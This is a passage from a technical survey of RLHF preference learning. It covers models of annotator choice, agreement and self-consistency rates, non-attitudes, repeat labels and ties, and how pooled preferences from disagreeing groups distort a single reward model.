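Regret also assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the segment ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that people consider what they think the agent can do. Suppose an annotator prefers a car to take a long, safe road instead of a short one along a cliff. This may be because the annotator doesn't mind a longer trip, or because they doubt that the car can stay on the cliff road. In their study, giving people different impressions of the agent's abilities significantly changed their choices. In simulations, training usually worked best when the assumed abilities were close to the theoretical ideal, which was often less than perfect ability.

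### Can instructions make people fit the model?

A developer can also try to change how people choose instead of improving the choice model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the same kind of delivery game. Groups of about 40 people saw each segment's partial return or regret on screen, and their choices followed that number more closely. Developers cannot do this in practice, because calculating the number requires the true reward.

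Training people to estimate the quantity themselves also worked, in groups of ten. When they moved to a different game, those trained on partial return kept using it, but those trained on regret matched the regret model no better than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them out. Rewording the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret.

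The people trained on partial return followed it closely, but the rewards inferred from their choices still performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could tell these effects apart because they had taught participants the reward. A developer who tells annotators to ignore a confident tone has no known reward to compare their choices with. The annotators' later choices would look the same whether the instruction had corrected a mistake or suppressed something they valued.

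### How accurate must the model of people be?

No model of human choice will be exact, and even small errors in the model can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for demonstrations with continuous actions, such as engine thrust. For any dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person has a strong habit at exactly the recorded actions, but only within ranges so narrow that the habit barely affects their overall behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

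Reassuringly, they also prove that the squared error in the reward's parameters is, on average, at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour. The constant c is a lower bound on how sharply the logarithm of each choice probability curves as the reward changes, and it must be positive for both the real person and the assumed model of them.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature at a given reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. The factor 2/c is about 19 if gaps never exceed 2, 113 if they never exceed 4, and 44,000 if they never exceed 10. The guarantee is therefore useful when annotators often choose the worse option, but weak when they almost never do. Real people may also violate the condition, and the paper includes a simple navigation problem where it does not hold.

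In experiments with simulated biases and with data from ten people playing a spacecraft landing game, the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model of behaviour got closer to the real behaviour. The reward in these experiments had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it was far simpler than a reward for written answers.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They object that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assume only one reward fits the data, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. For example, rewards of 0.04, 0.02 and 0 for three responses are numerically close to −0.04, −0.02 and 0 but rank the responses in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate use the STARC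 distance instead. Their robustness guarantee holds only if a person behaves exactly as the assumed model predicts for some reward close to the true one. It is not enough for the person to behave almost as the model predicts for the true reward.

A small mistake about patience shows why. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 99% of an immediate one, but the developer assumes no discounting. A detour earns 990 points and then, one step later, loses 1,000. The person is indifferent between taking it and staying put, because they value it at 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. The developer infers that the detour's points add up to zero, when they actually add up to −10. If both amounts were 100 times larger, the person would behave the same way, but the developer's error would be 1,000 points.

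The reassuring theorem avoids this problem by limiting the size of rewards and assuming that only one reward fits. If no step could gain or lose more than 5 points, a detour of this kind could hide a loss of at most 0.05. This protection comes from the limit on rewards, which the developer has to justify on grounds other than the person's behaviour. The hidden loss is also an error only if the person's impatience is a bias rather than part of what they want.

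## How inconsistent are annotators, and what kind of inconsistency is it?

In the running example, 12% of choices favour B over A. These may be momentary misjudgments, the choices of a minority who prefer B, or arbitrary picks by people who have no preference but have to answer. A developer might collect more labels in the first case, find out what the minority wants in the second, and drop the comparison in the third.

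Two rates help separate these cases: how often two annotators disagree about the same pair, and how often one annotator who sees the pair again contradicts their earlier choice. Neither rate would be zero even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. With a reward gap of 2, the model has each annotator choosing the higher-reward response 88% of the time, so two annotators would agree in 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of cases. One annotator judging the pair twice would repeat their choice equally often. Dataset papers usually report the first rate but rarely measure the second.

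### How often do annotators agree with each other?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on those they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected mistakes or persuaded people to set aside real differences in taste. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63%, but that is agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, not within one group.

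Recent agreement rates are no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, three annotators agreed on 57.6% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% for guessing.

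A model's accuracy can exceed the 71.4% that the research-report paper treats as a practical upper bound. If 83% of experts favour the same report, two randomly chosen experts agree only 72% of the time, but a model that always picks the favoured report matches 83% of the experts' labels.

Some papers instead report weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figure depends heavily on which labels the publishers kept. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890, which looks far better than any of the rates above. Its predecessor, HelpSteer2, originally left out samples with high disagreement, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 with those samples put back. It also reports 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each.

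### What do annotators disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all of them had only slight preferences or called it a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then tested the list on 50 more from each. A pair can have several causes.

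| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
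| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. The table supports a weaker claim, that annotators usually had something reasonable to disagree about, because it shows how the responses differed and not how firmly annotators held their views. An annotator who mildly prefers short answers might well choose the long one on another day, and the table would still count the pair under length.

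They also found that standard reward models trained on these datasets favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Asking the same person to label the same item twice tests their consistency directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that differences between people cannot explain a disagreement between two such labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies that collected repeat labels for pairwise choices. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%.

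Someone who picks the better response 80% of the time would also repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fixed reward gap of 1.4 produces that 80%, so inconsistent choices alone don't show that there is no reward behind them. People repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first rated "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The observed 68% also counts a change to "about the same" as a failure to repeat.

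In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it was partly wrong.

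Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. But noticing a swap depends on memory, attention and trust in the website. Participants did not compare the same two responses again, so the experiment does not show how many would have changed their minds. Participants also matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. This is more direct evidence about labels, but it again measures disagreement between people.

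### Is there a preference behind every response?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether responses express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper sorts annotators' responses into four types.

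| Type | What lies behind the response | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread response or misunderstood scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
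| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it |

Repeating an item later helps reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it helps reveal constructed preferences. Neither test detects an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "supportive", because that person's answers are consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is in two datasets where people give scores out of 100. In PRISM, annotators score responses. The researchers paired nearly identical prompts from the same annotator and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%). In PluriHarms, annotators score how harmful a prompt is. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold for a match from 0.90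 to 0.70. They found 240 inconsistent pairs out of 673 (35.7%).

Both percentages depend on what counts as a match. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the annotator may have been right to score them differently. A wider pool of PRISM pairs in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, gives 54.9%. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt is worse than the other. By the paper's classification, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the annotator correctly gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score.

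The three PluriHarms pairs that make the same request in different words are a cleaner test of consistency. An annotator's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also contains 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A response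 that only repeated the prompt received scores of 47 and 1.

These cases can't show how often people are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for a difference of at least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting and then found that every inconsistent score for such content was a non-attitude.

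An annotator's scores can also change when their choices would not. Someone who scores responses A, B and C at 60, 40 and 20 one day and 90, 70 and 50 the next has raised every score by 30 points, but would choose the same response from each pair on both days. This shift would not affect reward models trained on comparisons.

### Does inconsistency change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared how much each PluriHarms annotator's scores varied within one type of harm with how much a random selection of that person's scores varied. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half. The researchers report that removing the less consistent half changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other traits were weak predictors of who was inconsistent, so a developer could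 not use them to screen annotators in advance.

The flips are harder to interpret than they appear from the headline figure. In simulations that drew five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, but 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. Some flips therefore come from changing who votes. Careful distinctions can also count as inconsistency under this measure. An annotator who scores two mild requests at 20 and two severe ones at 80 has more varied scores than one who gives all four 80. Filtering could remove the more careful annotator, and the resulting harsher verdicts would not necessarily be more accurate. The researchers did not train reward models on filtered data, and they leave open whether doing so would help.

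They argue that carelessness does not explain the results, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. This argument is not quite conclusive, since people who read carefully elsewhere may well stop paying attention when asked to score a greeting. To the objection that repeating and rewording questions costs too much, they reply with an estimate that repeats could add as little as 5% to the cost of a dataset, which is a good answer if a small sample of repeats is enough. They also expect human feedback to remain important as developers turn to automatic checks, because safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on it.

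A more technical objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability separately. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types of inconsistency need different treatment, and that errors biased in one direction do not average out. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or how much it affects trained models.

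### What can an even split mean?

A richer model also needs data that can distinguish between its explanations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that ordinary comparisons cannot do this if they force a choice and do not record who made it. For example, at least three very different populations of annotators would produce an even split between two responses.

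| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator contradicts themselves | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a momentary preference that changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps with fixed preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The general theorem uses each annotator's *lean*, their probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B. Let μ be the average lean, τ the variance of the lean across annotators, and α the share of responses with no preference behind them. Here τ measures lasting disagreement. If people without a preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose, the share of choices for A is (1 + μ) / 2. The data therefore determine μ, but they fit every combination of τ and α that satisfies

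α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When 88% of people choose A over B, μ is 0.76. The share without a preference could be anything up to 24%, and τ could be anything up to 0.42. At one extreme, 88% of people always choose A and 12% always choose B. At the other, 76% always choose A and the remaining 24% have no preference, so half of them pick A. The Bradley–Terry model infers a reward gap of 2 in every case, and no number of further choices of the same kind would show which case is real.

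### How repeat labels isolate lasting disagreement

Suppose each annotator has their own fixed probability p of choosing A, and makes each choice independently. An annotator who judges the pair twice contradicts themselves if they choose A and then B, or B and then A, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over annotators gives

disagreement within annotators = 2 × average(p) − 2 × average(p²)

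Two different annotators, picked at random, both choose A with the average probability. So

disagreement between annotators = 2 × average(p) − 2 × [average(p)]²

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 2 × [average(p²) − average(p)²], which is twice the variance of p. The lean equals 2p − 1, so its variance τ is four times the variance of p, and

disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = τ / 2

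Momentary noise contributes equally to both rates and cancels. Only differences that last from one judgment to the next remain.

Anthropic's early agreement rate of 63% implies 37% disagreement. If we treat this as disagreement between random annotators and suppose that annotators would contradict themselves 20% of the time, the difference is 17 percentage points, so τ is 0.34. Slightly under half of the disagreement would then be lasting, and the rest momentary. If both rates refer to a single pair, about 75% of choices favour A.

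These figures still fit more than one population:

- 83% of annotators prefer A and 17% prefer B, and everyone picks their preferred response 89% of the time.
- 59% always choose A, and the other 41% choose it 41% of the time.
- 55.5% always choose A, 4.5% always choose B, and 40% have no preference.

About one person in six in the first population has a strong objection to A, but almost nobody in the other two does. Two labels per annotator are enough to measure how much lasting disagreement there is, but not to determine whether it comes from a few firm opponents or many lukewarm ones.

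The within-annotator and between-annotator disagreement rates must come from the same comparisons and the same kind of annotator. If we combined the 32% within-annotator rate from the study of ChatGPT users with the 28.6% between-annotator rate from the research reports, the estimate of lasting disagreement would be negative, which is impossible. An annotator's repeated answers must also be independent. If people remember a quarter of their answers and repeat them, the 20% within-annotator rate falls to 15%, and the apparent lasting part rises from 17 to 22 points. If their standards change between sessions, the within-annotator rate rises and the apparent lasting part shrinks.

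Lasting disagreement between annotators can come from a stable difference in how they interpret the task, as Saravanan and colleagues note, and not only from a difference in values. A bias that all annotators share, such as overrating a confident tone by the same amount, doesn't show up in the differences between them.

### What an abstain option adds

If annotators can say that they have no preference, α is the share who say so, and μ is still the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. If annotators used this option honestly, 40% of the last population in the illustration would abstain, and nobody in the first two would. Abstentions would not distinguish two fixed camps from people whose preferences change at random, because neither group abstains. A developer therefore needs both repeats and abstentions to determine μ, τ and α. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations,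 where a rule for deciding whether to collect more labels, personalise or ask further questions performed near chance when it had only forced choices.

Many interfaces don't let annotators call a tie. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that an early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, had a tie button, while the eight-point scale used for early Claude models had no midpoint. Some of the disagreement in Anthropic's early data may therefore come from annotators who would have called a tie.

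Ties can account for much of what looks like conflict. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the cases where two of the five retained annotators differed, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one answer. When both preferred an answer, they agreed well. If ties had not been allowed and annotators without a preference had chosen at random, about half of the differences involving a tie would have become opposite votes and the rest would have looked like agreement.

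Assuming that annotators with no preference choose at random is optimistic. An annotator with no preference who always picks the longer response gives the same label each time, so repeat labels would make this habit look like a lasting preference. An abstain option would reveal the lack of preference only if the annotator used it. A "no preference" answer can also mean that the responses are equally good, that the annotator cannot judge them, or that each is better in a different way. Separate options for these would help, since only the first is evidence that the two rewards are equal.

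## What does a single reward represent when annotators want different things?

Repeat labels can reveal that annotators differ in lasting ways, but the standard method still fits one reward to all of them. Training runs as usual because the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum whoever made the choices, but the resulting scores may not describe any real person's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) attributes the scores to a "mythical" user whose choices would best match all the annotators' choices combined.

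### Popular responses and beneficial responses

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives how a single reward model ranks responses when its annotators want different things. The paper uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. If every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, the fitted rewards rank the responses by their average win rate against all the others, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*.

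This happens because, when the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed one. The predicted average rises with the response's reward, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. How much people gain or lose from a response affects its reward only if it changes how often they choose it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose response A leaves the grant out and response B includes it. For 60% of users, A is worth 1 point more than B, for the other 40% it is worth 10 points less, and everyone chooses the response that is worth more to them. A then wins 60% of comparisons, so its inferred reward is log(60/40),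 or about 0.41, higher than B's. But A's average benefit relative to B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a model trained on the inferred reward writes A 60% of the time, while one trained on the average benefit would write it 3% of the time.

If the minority lost only 0.1 points, A's average benefit would be +0.56, but annotators would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns from such pooled comparisons will rank options by average benefit incorrectly for at least one population, even with unlimited data.

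Mistakes help a little, as they did with a single annotator. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, those who gain 1 from A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. A's win rate falls to 44%, so B comes out ahead, but by only 0.25 points instead of 3.4. If the majority grows to 70%, however, A wins 51% of the time even though users lose 2.3 points from it on average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, point out that with this 70/30 split A stays ahead however much the minority loses.

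Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the win-rate order matches the average-reward order when hidden context adds noise to every response's reward, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. Momentary misjudgments may fit this case. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because the same students lose heavily every time.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can choose C over A's closest rival, B, even if they prefer B to C.

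### The choice of opponents can change the winner

A response's average win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with. An earlier section showed this for cyclic preferences, but it can also happen when annotators simply disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type has rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and the other has 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. If developers draw the third response 2% of the time when they form pairs, DPO also ranks the second response highest. If they draw it 4% of the time, DPO ranks the first response highest, even though the annotators' preferences are the same and the data are unlimited.

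In another of their examples, one group wants long summaries, one wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the highest win rate but the lowest average reward, so the fitted rewards rank the summaries in the wrong order. The practical effect is modest. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a model trained on the fitted rewards would write the medium summary 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for one trained on the average rewards.

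To measure how often this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They then calculated how the answer options would rank if they were compared with each other. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136 (9%). One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. But when all options appeared equally often, the option next to it had the highest win rate, even though it was only the second or third choice of each political group.

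### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Hidden context can also come from the instructions annotators receive. In Anthropic's early preference dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data, and both together. They tested the models on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

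| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Identifies the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models give each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single reward. A response that annotators liked under one instruction and disliked under the other should have a wide distribution. The cautious score uses the 1st percentile of that distribution, so it penalises such responses.

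The distributional models indicated that information was missing from the combined data. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. The safety gain came entirely from the cautious score, since the same model's average score did worse than the standard model. The experiment tested which response each reward model scored higher and did not train a language model on the results.

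### Opposed groups can look indifferent

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe a disagreement that leaves no trace in pooled comparisons. They write each person's reward as a weighted sum of features of the response, such as relevance and style. Half the population has weights w, and the other half has the opposite weights, −w. If d is the difference between two responses' features, the share of people who choose the first is

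½σ(w · d) + ½σ(−w · d) = ½σ(w · d) + ½[1 − σ(w · d)] = ½

As the previous section showed, annotators can split evenly on a single pair either because two equal camps disagree or because everyone is indifferent. Here, both cases produce an even split on every pair, so comparing more responses does not help to tell them apart.

In the running example, suppose half the annotators give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 2 and 4. In the first half, 88% choose A over B, compared with 12% in the second, so the overall split is even. The other pairs also split evenly, so the fitted rewards are equal and training leaves the reference model unchanged. The equal rewards match the population average, which is 2 for each response. But with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the resulting model gives each half an average reward of 2, while a model trained for that half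 alone would give it 3.7.

An ICML 2026 position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, demonstrates the problem in a simulation. Two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes, and a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices had weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled choice rates (a typical error of about 9 percentage points) but 0.06 to 0.07 for the rates within each group (about 25 points). In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences moved further apart. A developer who checked only the pooled fit would miss the larger errors within groups, so the paper also proposes disclosure rules.

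The lemma applies when each person makes one choice, or when developers discard the record of who chose what. Linking two choices by the same person would reveal the two camps in the running example, because about 39.5% of people would choose both A over B and B over C, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. But Chidambaram and colleagues show that recovering each person's full set of weights requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons per person as there are features, each with a known choice probability. A reward model can easily have thousands of features.

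### Why one choice among three reveals more

The developer could instead show each person three responses and ask for the best. In the running example, the first half choose A, B and C with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the second half choose them with the same probabilities in reverse order. Together they choose A 44.1% of the time, B 11.7% and C 44.1%. Indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time.

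A short calculation explains the difference. For a small reward gap z, the probability of choosing the better of two responses is

σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48

There is no z² term, so equal and opposite gaps cancel when one averages over people. With three responses, the probability of choosing one that is z better than both others is

exp(z) / [exp(z) + 2] ≈ 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27

The square of a reward gap is positive whichever option the person prefers, so the squared gaps don't cancel out when averaged across people. The choice rate therefore depends on the spread of people's rewards as well as their average.

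One set of three responses still isn't enough. The rates of 44.1%, 11.7% and 44.1% would also arise if everyone agreed that A and C were each about 1.3 points better than B. Other comparisons must rule that out. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in econometrics in 2012. With unlimited people who each make one choice among three or more responses, the choices determine the whole distribution of weights, provided that:

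- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they choose according to the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model;
- the features vary enough to cover every direction, including small differences around zero;
- what people see does not depend on their preferences;
- very large weights are rare enough for the average, the average square and so on to determine the distribution.

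The result depends largely on the assumption that rewards are linear, because linearity connects a person's choice on one prompt to what somebody with the same weights would choose on another. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open question.

The test of this idea used simulated people, who each made one choice between short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two personalities, each making up 30% of the population, had exactly opposite weights, and a third made up the other 40%. The method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which personality each person has and training one language model for each personality. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted choices.

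| Method | First opposed group | Second opposed group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With three options, accuracy rose for the opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but fell slightly for the third group. The results were also far below those achieved when the true types were known. Part of the gain could come from lower estimation error, since each choice among three responses rejects two instead of one.

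A second experiment used opinion polls to simulate people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 two-way choices per person. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain (by 2.9 percentage points) and Pakistan (by 1.3), but less accurate for Indonesia (by 1.7) and Mexico (by 0.7).

### Why the average is a natural target for one model

Separate reward models for each group are useful only if the developer knows which one a user needs. Often the developer doesn't know, and sometimes answers should not vary between users, as with matters of fact or safety. In either case, the developer has to combine the groups' rewards into one.

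Shirali and colleagues argue that the groups' rewards should be combined as a weighted sum. Each group's rewards can still shift by a constant, and a sensible rule should pick the same winner after such a shift. Ranking each response by the reward of the group that likes it least fails this test, just as taking the lowest score from several reward models did earlier. A weighted sum passes because the shift changes every response's total by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums pass. Weighting everyone equally then gives the plain average.

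The proof covers only rules that score a response using nothing but people's rewards for that response. Regret avoids this restriction because it measures how far each group falls short of its own best outcome, so the constant cancels. Chidambaram and colleagues combine their models by minimising the largest regret of any group. In the poll experiment, this reduced the largest regret to 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. The case for using the average is therefore strong, but the data could support other rules too.

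### What the average costs to learn

A developer who wants the average reward across annotators generally cannot recover it from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 51.2% of people choose A over B. Everyone might find A about 0.05 points better, or 70% might find it 1 point better and 30% find it 10 points worse, for an average of −2.3. In both populations, each person's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, and more anonymous comparisons of A and B would not show which population produced the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any continuous link function.

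Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can matter in the worst case. If each person's rewards lie between 0 and k and each makes one comparison, then for any learning method there is a population for which the best attainable average reward is at least

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

times what the method achieves. For rewards between 0 and 4, the factor is about 2.07, so no method can guarantee even half of the best average. Nash learning comes close to this limit. Standard RLHF can do much worse, with a factor that may grow exponentially with k when a penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose authors include one from the original study, analyse a version that clips extreme rewards and conclude that RLHF is a decent way to serve average welfare. The analysis in *Distortion of AI Alignment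 Revisited* centres on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those that the model wrote before RLHF. That matters because worst-case populations need not resemble real ones. The ratio also requires a meaningful zero point for rewards, which comparisons don't provide.

Shirali and colleagues show how to learn the average with richer data. A member of every type judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. If the types' reward gaps between A and B are g₁, g₂ and so on, and they choose independently, then

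P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(g₁) × exp(g₂) × … = exp(g₁ + g₂ + …)

Among unanimous verdicts, the log-odds of A are therefore the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average gap. For example, if two types have gaps of 2 and −1, both choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time. The log-odds are 1, and dividing by two gives the average gap of 0.5.

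In that example, the developer discards the 68% of verdicts on which the types disagree. The discarded share can be far higher. The Pell Grant example with Bradley–Terry choices needs five equally common types, three that gain 1 from A and two that lose 10. All five choose B in 1.9% of comparisons and A in about one in 1.2 billion. The developer would soon learn that B is better on average, but could not measure the average gap, which is 3.4.

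Changing the loss does not avoid this waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly and depends on the responses only through their policy and reference probabilities must discard every disagreement if it is always to find the right policy. A developer can use all the data by training a reward model for each type and then averaging them, but this requires training and storing several models. If the developer knows only which pairs of choices came from the same person, they can still estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct the DPO loss.

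They tested the unanimous loss with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of annotator, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. The loss raised reward models' agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they drew new choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so the experiment confirms that the loss has a better target but doesn't account for the labels a real developer would have to discard.

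### Recovering the average from anonymous data

Impossibility results assume that annotators' rewards can differ in any way. Limiting those differences, or recording something besides the choice, can make the average reward identifiable.

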